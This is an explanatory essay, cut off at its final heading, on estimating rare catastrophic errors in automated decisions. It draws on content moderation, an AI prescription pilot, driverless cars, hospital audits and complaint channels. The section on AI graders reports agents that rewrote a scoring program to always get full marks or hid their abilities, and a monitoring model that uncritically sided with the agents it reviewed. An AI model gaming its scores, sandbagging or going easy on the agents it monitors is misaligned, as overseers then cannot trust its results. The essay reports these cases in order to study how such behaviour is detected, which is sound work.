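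Meta samples views rather than posts, so a post that a million people see is far more likely to enter the sample than one that ten people see. This is a simple form of severity weighting, and Meta says it assumes harm is proportional to the number of views. That assumption is reasonable for upsetting pictures but much less so for a terrorist recruitment video, which might reach only ten people and persuade one of them to act.

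The samples give precise estimates for common violations. In the second quarter of 2026, violent and graphic content accounted for 0.20% to 0.21% of views on Facebook, and nudity and sexual activity for 0.07% to 0.08%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

The most serious violations are often too rare for sampling to estimate their prevalence. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2019 Edition* (2019) listed four such areas: child nudity and sexual exploitation, sales of regulated goods, suicide and self-injury, and terrorist propaganda. Samples of views often contained too few violations for an estimate, and sometimes none, so the company published only an upper limit of 0.04% of views for each area in the third quarter of 2019. In August 2020, Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2020) put terrorist propaganda, drug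 sales, firearm sales, and suicide and self-injury each below 0.05%.

An upper limit of 0.04% allows up to 400,000 harmful views in every billion. By the rule of three, a uniform sample of 7,500 views with no violations is enough to establish that limit. Meta's samples may be much larger, since they sometimes contain violations and are not always uniform.

Such a limit is also a poor indicator of change. If the true prevalence of terrorist propaganda rose tenfold, from 0.001% to 0.01%, it would still be well below the 0.04% limit. Meta cautions that its upper limits can move by a few hundredths of a percentage point between reports without any real change in prevalence, so an ordinary fluctuation could be nearly as large as the limit itself.

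Changes in how reviewers label samples can affect a prevalence estimate as much as chance does. The estimated prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this apparent increase to changes in reviewers' training and procedures.

Meta does not rely on these samples to find violations. In the same quarter, Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 2.6 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that collects them. More than 660,000 of these concerned inappropriate contact with children, such as an adult asking a child for sexual images. The prevalence samples exclude private messages, where much of this contact could take place.

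### What Meta's precision figures leave out

Meta also removes content that broke no rule. It measures these mistakes with a second sample, drawn from content it has acted against. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines precision as correctly removed items divided by all removed items. According to Meta, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026, so about one removal in eleven or twelve was wrong.

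Precision looks much better when wrong removals are compared with everything people post. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts them at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items produced in that quarter. But 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million, so the number of mistakes could still be very large.

The precision figure counts every mistake equally, whether the item removed was a holiday photograph or a video that was the only public evidence of a killing. Suppose one removal in 100,000 was a mistake as harmful as the second. If Meta eliminated all of those mistakes and changed nothing else, precision would rise from 91% to 91.001%. If it made ten times as many, precision would fall to 90.991%. Rounding to the nearest percentage point would hide both changes.

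Precision also ignores harmful content that Meta failed to remove. A company could raise its precision by removing only the most obvious violations. Prevalence measures some of the harmful content left up, so the two figures are more informative together, but neither weights mistakes by their consequences.

Averaging over a long period can also hide a short failure. Meta reported that a bug more than doubled the number of wrong removals during "a very brief period" in the last quarter of 2025. If wrong removals doubled for three days out of 92, their total for the quarter would rise by only about 3%, and precision would fall from 90% to about 89.7%. An auditor who saw only the quarterly average would have little reason to suspect a failure.

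### Automated prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing a system in which Doctronic, a health technology company, uses AI to decide whether patients can renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. A single mistake could injure someone. The system checks the patient's identity and prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It cannot start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled drugs, and it has to refer complicated cases to a doctor.

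The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the terms, which gradually replace full review with sampling. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is still headed "Draft". The last column of the table applies the rule of three, counting one renewal per patient.

| Phase | What doctors review | Upper limit if they find no serious errors |
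|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every decision for the first 250 patients, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | 1.2% |
| 2 | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients, afterwards | 0.3% |
| 3 | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, afterwards | Depends on the number of renewals |

If Phase 1 produced no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1 renewal in 83. If the software did not change between the first two phases, Utah could combine their results, and finding no serious errors among all 1,250 patients would lower that limit to 0.24%, or about 1 in 417. A system that made a serious error in 1 renewal in 1,000 would have a 78% chance of completing Phase 1 without one, and a 29% chance of completing both phases without one.

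Doctronic's proposal, which forms part of the agreement, also cites a study its chief executive co-wrote, covering 500 online consultations. The AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of them, and the study found no "clinical hallucinations", meaning invented medical information. Even with none found in 500 cases, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%.

Whether these limits are low enough depends on how much harm the errors do. The list of permitted drugs includes vitamins and allergy tablets, for which a wrong renewal would usually do little harm. It also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can cause dangerous ones in some patients with heart disease. The agreement sets the same 5% to 10% review rate for all renewals in Phase 3. Doctors could find more of the dangerous errors with the same number of reviews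 if they checked a larger share of renewals for the riskier drugs.

Suppose that in Phase 3 the system renewed 10,000 prescriptions a month and made one dangerous error among them. Doctors would review between 500 and 1,000 renewals a month. After a year, they would have a 46% chance of having seen at least one of the 12 dangerous renewals at the lower review rate, and a 72% chance at the higher one. To reach a 95% chance, they would need 59 months at the lower rate or 29 at the higher, but the agreement lasts 12 months and the state can extend it only once, by up to 12 more.

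For errors too rare to appear in the monthly sample, the main protection is the agreement's other checks. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor to review any renewal, and automatic triggers refer cases with conflicting information or possible complications. Another AI model checks every conversation. Doctronic must also tell the state about any complaint or harmful outcome it learns of.

### The Utah pilot's results and the dispute over it

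About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an update in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had graded the cases in which its system and the doctors disagreed, and rated them all between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team had tried to make the system misbehave and found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely.

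The absence of reported incidents is weak evidence about the AI's own error rate, because in Phase 1 a doctor has to approve each renewal before the patient receives it. Disagreements between the AI and the doctors are better evidence. Grading them by risk also gives the state more information than a simple agreement rate, since a system that agreed with doctors 99% of the time could be safe or dangerous depending on the other 1%.

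On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot of AI prescription renewals immediately. They were concerned that the AI would authorise renewals without the necessary clinical oversight. The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It said that the pilot was still in Phase 1, so a doctor was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. It also said that Doctronic would have to demonstrate consistent safety before moving to the next phase, and invited the board to examine the results.

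The state's answer is convincing for Phase 1, but the board's objection is stronger for the later phases. By Phase 3, at least 90% of the renewals will not be seen by a doctor unless someone or something flags them. The reviews in the first two phases can show that serious errors are not common, but not that they are rarer than 1 in 1,000. Showing that would take about 3,000 reviews with no serious errors, and even a rate of 1 in 1,000 might be too high for some of the drugs on the list.

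### Driverless cars and fatal crashes

A fatal crash involving a driverless car almost always comes to light, so the operator does not need a sample to find its worst failures. But driverless cars have not driven enough for operators to measure how often such crashes happen.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. Road crashes in the US then killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a company would need 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

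Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. As with the agency's catastrophic errors, an estimate that precise requires about 96 cases.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has since driven far more than any test fleet could have in 2016. By the end of September 2025, its cars had covered about 127 million miles without a driver. That was less than half the distance Kalra and Paddock had calculated for a record without a death, and the cars had already been in at least two fatal crashes. In San Francisco, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck him.

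Crashes involving Waymo cars killed two people in 127 million miles. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about 1.4 deaths over that distance. The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate runs from about 0.2 to 5.7 deaths per 100 million miles, so Waymo could be several times safer than human drivers or several times more dangerous. Nothing suggests that the Waymo caused the death in either crash, but the national figure also counts deaths regardless of fault, so excluding crashes that other drivers caused would be unfair unless they were excluded from both figures. The national rate also includes fast rural roads, which have more deaths per mile than the city streets where Waymo has done most of its driving.

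The evidence on less severe crashes is much stronger. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a vehicle matches the human injury rate, and Waymo passed that distance long ago. Waymo's own comparison found roughly 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had on the same roads, though nearly all of that evidence comes from injuries.

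A large fall in injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, because many of the same mistakes cause both. The size of the fall in deaths is less certain, because software might avoid nearly all the everyday collisions that human drivers have and still occasionally make a mistake that no human would.

Waymo has tried to fill the gap with simulation. In 2021, it reported tests in which its software drove through reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. These tests show how the software handles situations in which human drivers have had fatal crashes, but they cannot include fatal situations that only driverless cars would create.

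Even a complete record of crashes leaves out dangerous driving that happens to hurt nobody, such as when Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses.

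## Hospital comparisons of record review, triggers and staff reports

Organisations that automate decisions rarely check the same decisions in several ways, so they seldom learn what each method misses. For decades, hospital researchers have searched the same set of patient records for harm using two or three methods and compared the results.

Most of the harm in these studies is common and comes from human care. The researchers count adverse events, which are injuries that medical care caused or contributed to and that led to extra monitoring, treatment or time in hospital, or to death. Infected wounds and falls are typical examples. Not every adverse event is an error, because some are unavoidable. The studies are useful here as evidence about the methods, but they provide little evidence about how often automated systems go wrong.

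### How the Global Trigger Tool works

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), an independent US organisation, developed the Global Trigger Tool in 2003 because reading whole patient records took too long. A trigger is a clue in the record that something may have gone wrong, such as an order for naloxone (a drug that reverses opioid overdoses), a sharp fall in haemoglobin or an unplanned return to surgery.

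The hospital first draws a random sample of records of discharged patients. Two or three trained staff, usually nurses or pharmacists, scan each record for triggers, often with a limit of 20 minutes. When they find one, they read further to see whether care harmed the patient. Many triggers have an innocent explanation. For example, a patient may return to hospital within 30 days for an unrelated reason. A doctor then checks the findings, and the team grades each injury from E to I on the NCC MERP index.

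Because the hospital draws the random sample before anyone looks for triggers, the triggers only save time on the sampled records. Nobody checks the other records for triggers, so the sample is no more likely than any other random sample to include a rare event.

A university hospital in Linköping, Sweden, reviewed 20 random records a month for four years, a total of 960 out of 128,100 admissions (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014, *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*). An event that happened once in 100,000 admissions would have had about a 1% chance of appearing in the sample.

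The sample was large enough for the harm the hospital wanted to measure. Reviewers found 271 adverse events, and 20.5% of the patients had at least one. Eight of the events contributed to a death, or one for every 120 records. Such a small sample could find fatal harm because it was more than 800 times as common in this hospital as catastrophic errors are in the agency example.

### Three methods on the same records

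The best-known comparison is *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater…*, by Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011). They randomly sampled 795 records of adults who, in October 2004, stayed more than a day in one of three large US hospitals with well-developed safety programmes. The researchers searched the records with the Global Trigger Tool and the Patient Safety Indicators, a set of automated checks on the diagnosis codes that hospitals record at discharge. They also looked for each hospital's staff reports.

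| Severity of harm | Global Trigger Tool | Discharge codes | Staff reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary, needed treatment (E) | 204 | 23 | 0 |
| Temporary, caused or prolonged a hospital stay (F) | 124 | 7 | 2 |
| Permanent (G) | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Needed life-saving treatment (H) | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Death (I) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 354 | 35 | 4 |

The trigger tool found about ten times as many events as the discharge codes and nearly ninety times as many as the staff reports. The difference was much smaller for the most severe harm, because the discharge codes identified as many deaths as the trigger tool did.

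It is unclear whether the trigger tool and the discharge codes found the same four deaths. If they did, the codes added no deaths, but if they found four different ones, the trigger tool missed half of the fatal events. The study's total of 393 events is the sum of the three columns, so either no two methods found the same event or the researchers counted some events twice. Only about six patients with an adverse event died, fewer than the eight fatal events in the total, so some of those entries must concern the same patient.

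To estimate how much each method missed, a doctor-led team at one hospital separately reviewed everything on file about each sampled patient, including records from outside the hospital stay. This review could not find harm that nobody had recorded. Measured against it, the trigger tool had a sensitivity of 94.9%, the discharge codes 5.8% and staff reports zero. These figures are for patients with at least one adverse event, so a method could miss two of a patient's three injuries and still count as having detected harm to that patient. A broader set of discharge codes had a sensitivity of 46.6%, but wrongly flagged about 10% of unharmed patients.

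The IHI partly funded the study, and all its authors had ties to the institute. Other hospitals have since found large gaps too. In Linköping, staff had reported only 17 of the 271 adverse events, or 6.3%.

*Adverse events identified by a trigger tool as indicators of patient safety* (Pierdevara, Porcel-Gálvez and Eiras, 2025) compared the methods on 360 random records in Portugal. Reviewers spent an average of 27.4 minutes per record and found 564 adverse events that had occurred in hospital, against 50 in staff reports. The 564 included 84 uses of restraints and 81 readmissions, which are triggers and do not necessarily involve an injury. Without them, the total is 399, about eight times the number in staff reports.

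### Staff reports cover every patient

These comparisons count only the harm that staff reporting finds among the sampled patients, so its very poor results understate its value. Linköping's staff could report harm to any of the 128,100 patients admitted, while the reviewers read fewer than 1% of the records.

If the sample was typical, the hospital had about 36,000 adverse events over the four years. At a reporting rate of 6.3%, staff would have reported about 2,300 of them, more than eight times the 271 that reviewers found. For an event that happened once in 100,000 admissions, the same reporting rate would give about an 8% chance of at least one report, compared with a 1% chance that the random sample would include one.

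Staff may be more likely to report a disaster than a mild infection, or less likely if they fear blame. The 17 reports in Linköping are too few to show which, and Rutberg and colleagues do not break them down by severity. But a method that misses nearly all harm can still detect rare events better than a thorough review of a small sample.

### The effect of the reviewers

Even for common harm, estimates vary widely between hospitals. In *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools*, Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues (2022) combined 54 studies covering 194,470 admissions. They estimated that there were 30 adverse events per 100 admissions overall and that 26% of admissions had at least one. The expected range for a new study of the same kind was 5 to 165 events per 100 admissions, which can exceed 100 because one patient can have several events.

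Part of this range reflects real differences, such as older patients having more adverse events. The reviewers' experience also seems to matter. Studies with experienced reviewers found 41 events per 100 admissions, and those with inexperienced reviewers found 12. Experience may not explain the whole gap, because the studies also differed in other ways and half did not report their reviewers' experience.

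A threefold gap is still much larger than chance variation in most of these samples. The count of 271 events in Linköping, for example, has a margin of error of roughly 12%. A larger sample would not correct for reviewers who miss harm.

### Searching every record for triggers

Hospitals with electronic records can have software check every patient's record for triggers, so they no longer depend on a sample. The software can also run each night, while staff still have time to help the patient.

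False alarms are the main difficulty with triggers. In *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records*, Musy, Ausserhofer and colleagues (2018) reviewed 11 studies. The typical trigger pointed to a confirmed adverse event 40% of the time, but the figure ranged from 0% to 100%. For naloxone, it ranged from 20% to 91% across five studies. Broader triggers can be much less accurate. In a study of Sicilian hospitals, *Assessing the development and implementation of the Global Trigger Tool method*, the use of blood products was the only trigger in 483 cases, and reviewers found two adverse events among them.

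Automated triggers also miss many injuries. In one study in the review by Musy and colleagues, software missed 20 of the 44 injuries from medicines and both pressure ulcers. In another, which covered only pressure ulcers, software found 28 of 40 cases (a sensitivity of 70%) and wrongly flagged 22 other patients (a false alarm rate of 4.8%).

In the pressure ulcer study, about 8% of the patients had an ulcer, and 56% of the flags were right. If the same software, with the same sensitivity and false alarm rate, were used to detect something that affected one patient in 100,000, only about one flag in 6,900 would be right.

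The Global Trigger Tool would do even worse with an event that rare. Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson (2025) collected 100 studies for *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients*, but only about a third of the studies reported any measure of accuracy. The tool's average sensitivity was 86.6% and its average false alarm rate was 31.8%. A trigger that accurate would flag 3.2 million of the agency's 10 million decisions and catch 87 of the 100 catastrophic errors. Reviewers would read about 37,000 flagged decisions for each catastrophic error they caught, less than three times as efficient as picking decisions at random.

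### Triggers for an error that occurs once in 100,000 decisions

The agency would need a trigger with far fewer false alarms. Suppose it had one with a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, which flagged ordinary errors no more often than correct decisions. It would flag 90 of the 100 catastrophic errors and about 100,000 other decisions. Reviewers would find one catastrophic error for every 1,112 flagged decisions they read, compared with one in 100,000 for decisions picked at random.

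If p is the rate of catastrophic errors, s the trigger's sensitivity and f its false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

ps/(ps + (1 − p)f).

When errors are very rare, this is close to ps/f. Halving the false alarm rate therefore nearly halves the number of files reviewers must read per error found. Raising the sensitivity from 90% to 99% reduces that number only from 1,112 to 1,011, but the trigger then misses one in every 100 catastrophic errors instead of ten.

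The table keeps the sensitivity at 90% and changes only the false alarm rate.

| False alarm rate | Decisions flagged | Reviews per catastrophic error found | Reviewer hours at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500,000 | 5,557 | 83,000 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 1,112 | 17,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,090 | 112 | 1,700 |
| 0.01% | 1,090 | 12 | 180 |
| 0.001% | 190 | 2 | 32 |

Most flags would be false unless the false alarm rate was below about 0.0009%. But the agency can tolerate many false alarms if the errors it catches are serious enough. At a false alarm rate of 1%, reviewers would spend about 185 hours for each catastrophic error they found, which is little time to spend preventing a wrongful prosecution.

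Reviewers may tire of false alarms, though. Someone reading flagged files full time, at ten minutes each, would read about 12,000 a year and encounter a catastrophic error roughly once a month. That reviewer could easily get into the habit of clearing files quickly, and clearing a correctly flagged file means the error is missed despite the trigger.

### Measuring what a trigger misses

The agency could easily measure the trigger's false alarm rate. Nearly all of its decisions are free of catastrophic errors, so the rate is almost exactly the share of decisions flagged. Sensitivity is much harder to measure because the agency would have to find the errors the trigger missed.

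In the example, the ten missed errors are spread among about 9.9 million unflagged decisions, or roughly one in a million. Reviewers would have to read about 2.6 million randomly chosen unflagged decisions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

A smaller sample would barely distinguish a good trigger from a poor one. In a sample of 10,000 unflagged decisions, reviewers would find no catastrophic errors 99% of the time if the trigger had caught 90 of the 100 errors, and 95% of the time if it had caught only 50.

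Hospitals can measure sensitivity because harm is common. Classen and colleagues found adverse events in a third of admissions, so a full review of a few hundred patients gave them plenty of cases to compare with the trigger tool's results. The agency would need about 35 known catastrophic errors to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within ten percentage points. Finding that many would take about 3.5 million random reviews.

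It could instead test the trigger on errors that people had complained about, but those may be the easiest to notice. It could also plant errors in test files. That would show how well the trigger finds the kinds of error its designers thought of, such as a claimant with two records under different names, but not the kinds they overlooked.

### AI graders that read every decision

A trigger looks for a few specified clues, whereas an AI model can read the whole file for each of the 10 million decisions and judge whether the decision was right. Such graders have improved quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well they find errors in policy research papers. Early reasoning models, from about 18 months before the study, found around 30% of the errors. The best models found about five in six by February 2026, and one found 99% by July. The lowest price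 of finding half of the errors also fell about 90-fold in a year.

The 99% sensitivity figure applies to papers with a single error each. The researchers used a different model to measure how often the reported errors were real, so the figure cannot show how many false alarms come with that sensitivity.

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) examined both sides of that trade-off. They had AI models read logs of other AI agents' work that people had already checked for misbehaviour. In one log, an agent had altered the scoring program so that it always received full marks. With the false alarm rate set at 5%, the best models caught nearly all cheating of this kind and about 80% of cases in which an agent hid its abilities, but catching more cases meant accepting more false alarms.

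A grader with a sensitivity of 99% and a false alarm rate of 5% would flag about 500,000 of the agency's decisions, including 99 of the 100 catastrophic errors. Only about one flag in 5,050 would be for a catastrophic error, and checking them all would take 83,000 hours, or about 42 people working full time for a year. That is still far better than spending 50,000 hours on a random sample, which would find about three catastrophic errors. But most of the work would shift from reading decisions to checking flags, and cheaper AI would not reduce that work unless it also raised fewer false alarms.

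A second AI model could help by checking the flags. If its false alarms were unrelated to the original grader's, it would repeat only 5% of them, leaving about 25,000. But the two models' mistakes may overlap, as with any pair of safeguards. If the second model repeated half of the false alarms, about 250,000 would remain.

Even a grader that never made a mistake would flag 100,000 ordinary errors along with the 100 catastrophic ones. The agency could correct the ordinary errors, which would be worthwhile, but to find the catastrophic ones quickly it would need the grader to judge severity as well, which the file may not reveal.

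Hall and Thompson conclude that AI graders are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet for catching nearly every case. An auditor can correct the share of flagged cases for the grader's known mistakes:

error rate = (flagged share − f)/(s − f).

If a grader with a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% flags 12.5% of cases, the true rate is (0.125 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 10%.

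This correction fails for the agency's catastrophic errors, which together add only about 0.001 percentage points to the share of decisions flagged. If auditors estimated a 5% false alarm rate from 10,000 decisions that people had confirmed as correct, the margin of error would be about 0.43 percentage points, more than 400 times the amount that catastrophic errors add. A small change in the false alarm rate would look the same as a huge increase in catastrophic errors.

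A grader may also accept the reasoning of the system it is checking. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used AI to help read about 1,300 transcripts from a swarm of agents involved in a hack. According to Hall and Thompson, METR spent roughly $400,000 on the analysis and found that its AI reader often "uncritically" sided with the agent whose transcript it was reading. If the agency's software merged two claimants' records, a grader that saw only the merged file could also treat them as one person, because the file might no longer contain evidence that they were different people.

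## What complaints, appeals and incident reports bring to light

If an agency's software merges a claimant's record with a stranger's, the claimant may spot the mistake as soon as the decision letter arrives, because the letter mentions a job they never had. People often know facts about their own case that are missing from the file, and they find out how the decision affected them.

A complaint channel is any way for affected people, staff or outsiders to report a suspected error, including appeals and incident reports. Nearly all of the agency's 10 million decisions affect someone who might notice a mistake, so the agency does not have to guess in advance which decisions are dangerous.

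Let r be the chance that someone reports a given catastrophic error. If people report independently of one another, the chance that the agency hears about at least one of K such errors is

1 − (1 − r)^K.

If people report a fraction r of catastrophic errors, their reports are as likely to reveal at least one as a random review of the same fraction of all decisions. At a reporting rate of 3%, the matching review would cover 300,000 of the year's decisions. The table shows the effect of different reporting rates, given the agency's 100 catastrophic errors a year.

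| Share of catastrophic errors reported | Reports of them a year, on average | Chance of at least one report | Random reviews that would find as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% | 100,000 |
| 3% | 3 | 95% | 300,000 |
| 6% | 6 | 99.8% | 600,000 |
| 20% | 20 | Almost 100% | 2 million |

For the same reason, staff reports at the Linköping hospital could cover rare harm better than its record reviews.

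Reviewers still have to search the complaints for catastrophic errors. If 1% of the agency's decisions lead to a complaint, the agency receives 100,000 a year, and at a 6% reporting rate only six of them concern catastrophic errors. Reviewers reading in random order would go through about 16,700 files for each catastrophic error found, which is only six times better than picking decisions at random. But complainants usually describe what happened to them, which the decision log does not record. If 1,000 complaints mention a prosecution, an eviction or a death, and those include all six catastrophic errors, reviewers who start there will read about 167 files for each one.

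The formula also assumes that people report errors independently of one another. If a fault produces errors that nobody outside the agency can see, the reporting rate for that fault is zero, however many people it harms.

### Drug reactions too rare for trials

Medicine regulators rely on reports because the trials they require before approval are usually too small to reveal rare harm. If a drug injures one patient in 10,000, about 30,000 people have to take it for a 95% chance that at least one injury appears. Doctors then have to recognise that injury as a side effect, which is difficult if people also develop the same illness without the drug.

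RotaShield was the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. About 7,000 infants received it in studies before US regulators licensed it, according to the CDC, the US public health agency. The vaccine later turned out to cause intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. The CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* puts the extra risk at one or two cases per 10,000 infants. At that rate, about one extra case would occur among 7,000 vaccinated infants.

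One extra case is hard to notice because some infants develop intussusception without the vaccine. According to CDC figures, about 51 in every 100,000 infants in New York were hospitalized with it each year before the vaccine, so 7,000 infants followed for a year would have three or four cases anyway. Researchers had seen five cases in the 27 trials before approval, too few to distinguish a side effect from coincidence.

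Regulators approved the vaccine on 31 August 1998. By 7 July 1999, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a national database of suspected reactions, had received 15 reports of intussusception in vaccinated infants. All 15 infants recovered. Fourteen of the reports were spontaneous, meaning they did not come from a search for cases.

Infants had received an estimated 1.5 million doses, and at the New York rate about 15 of them would have developed intussusception within a week of a dose by chance. The fifteen reports therefore did not prove that the vaccine was dangerous, but they were worrying because doctors report only a fraction of the reactions they see, so there were probably many more cases.

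On 15 July, the CDC advised doctors to postpone the vaccine until November while it collected more data. Its two large investigations with other health authorities produced the estimate of one or two extra cases per 10,000. *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches* dates the manufacturer's withdrawal of the vaccine to 15 October 1999. A week later, the government's vaccine advisers voted to stop recommending it. The reports had revealed the problem in less than a year, but measuring the risk required a planned study.

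Publicity then raised the number of reports. By the end of 1999, VAERS had received 112 reports of cases that began before 15 August. Some of the increase came from new cases and ordinary delays, but much of it probably came from doctors who heard the warning and reported cases they had not reported earlier. An organisation that treated its complaint count as an error count could mistake the effect of publicity for a sudden rise in harm.

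The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines ran much larger trials. RotaTeq's covered 71,725 infants (Damlo, 2007, *CDC Reports on Postmarketing Safety of the Rotateq Vaccine*). These trials ruled out a risk as high as RotaShield's, but *Childhood Intussusception* reports that studies after approval found one or two extra cases per 100,000 infants in some countries. Those cases are about as rare as the agency's catastrophic errors. Even if every infant in the RotaTeq trial had received the vaccine, the trial would have contained only about one extra case.

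### How much goes unreported

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, combined 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers searched intensively for drug reactions, so they could estimate how many had reached the official reporting system. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

Severe harm is more likely to prompt a report in some settings. In five studies of general practice, a median of 95% of all adverse drug reactions went unreported, compared with 80% of the more serious ones, so doctors reported serious reactions about four times as often as reactions overall. In five hospital studies, however, 95% of serious reactions went unreported. In studies that followed a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median was 85%.

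More recent estimates vary even more. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away as if burnt. The national programme received reports of only 4% of the 674 cases that occurred over six years. At one Australian centre, staff reported 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. In a group of 80 patients with anaphylaxis, a sudden and dangerous allergic reaction, the figure was 47.5%.

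A legal or professional duty to report does not guarantee reports. German doctors have to report suspected adverse drug reactions, but only 43% of the general practitioners in one survey knew this, according to *Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions*. Making reporting easier can bring in mostly mild cases. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* notes that the growth in reports to the EU's database seems to come mainly from non-serious reactions reported by people who are not health professionals.

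With reporting rates this uncertain, a complaint count is a poor guide to the number of errors. If the agency received six well-founded reports of catastrophic errors, the true total would be about 8 at a reporting rate of 72% and 150 at 4%. To narrow that range, the agency would need to estimate how many errors every channel had missed.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The success rate of appeals looks more like an error rate, because a second decision-maker has ruled on each case. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US Medicare programme, insurers often require doctors to get approval before treatment, and many use algorithms to help decide. KFF, a US health research organisation, counted nearly 50 million of these decisions in 2023, including 3.2 million refusals. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals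 succeeded at least in part.

Successful appeals amount to 9.6% of all refusals, and nobody reconsidered the 88% that patients did not challenge, so the 82% success rate on appeal is not the share of all refusals that were mistakes. If every successful appeal corrected a mistake, that share could be anywhere from about 10% to 98%. Some appeals succeed because the doctor sends a missing document, so the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available.

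The reversal rate depends heavily on who appeals. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 claims and 100 of the refusals are wrong. If half of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, along with 2% of the others, there will be 50 justified appeals and 18 unjustified ones. An accurate appeals panel will reverse 74% of the decisions it hears. If the agency makes appealing so hard that only 5% of the wrongly refused claimants do it, and 2% of the others still appeal, the reversal rate will fall to 22%, even though the error rate is still 10%.

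In a lawsuit filed in 2023 against UnitedHealth, a large Medicare Advantage insurer, the plaintiffs allege that the nH Predict algorithm, which estimates how long patients will need nursing care after leaving hospital, has an error rate above 90%. They base this on patients winning more than 90% of their appeals, but they also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, appeals have overturned about 0.18% of the refusals and provide almost no evidence about the rest. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

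A random sample is much better at estimating this kind of error rate. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department published a review of 250 randomly chosen refusals that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. It found that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. With 250 cases, the margin of error is roughly four percentage points. A sample of that size would almost certainly miss a fatal refusal that occurs once in 100,000, but the bereaved family might well complain.

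### People who do not complain

Complaint channels work only if someone notices a problem, suspects that a decision caused it and can report it. An applicant whom recruitment software ranks 400th because it misread a date usually gets the same form letter as everyone else, or no letter, and has no way of knowing about the mistake.

People have good reason to keep quiet about errors in their favour. Few benefit claimants are likely to appeal against being paid too much. Some of these errors are dangerous. If Doctronic's system wrongly renews a blood thinner that a patient asked for, the patient has no reason to complain unless it causes bleeding. Others harm a stranger, such as a pedestrian injured by a driver who should have lost their licence because of poor eyesight.

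Some people know that a decision was wrong but cannot appeal, perhaps because they are too ill, have missed the deadline, do not speak the language or cannot afford help. The most harmful errors can also leave people the least able to complain. For example, a patient recovering from a stroke, whose insurer has just stopped paying for nursing care, may have to gather medical records within days.

People who die because of an automated error cannot complain, and their relatives can do so only if they suspect that a decision played a part. When a triage system gives a patient low priority and the patient dies that night, the family may see the death as the natural course of the illness and never learn that software ranked the case.

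These gaps are easy to overlook because other complaints keep arriving. Suppose that an agency makes 100 catastrophic errors a year, that nobody outside it can notice 50 of them, and that people report 6% of the rest. The agency would receive three reports a year on average, and would have a 95% chance of receiving at least one. Its managers could investigate every report thoroughly and believe that the channel was working, even though nobody outside the agency could have reported half of the errors.

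### Waymo cars and school buses in Austin

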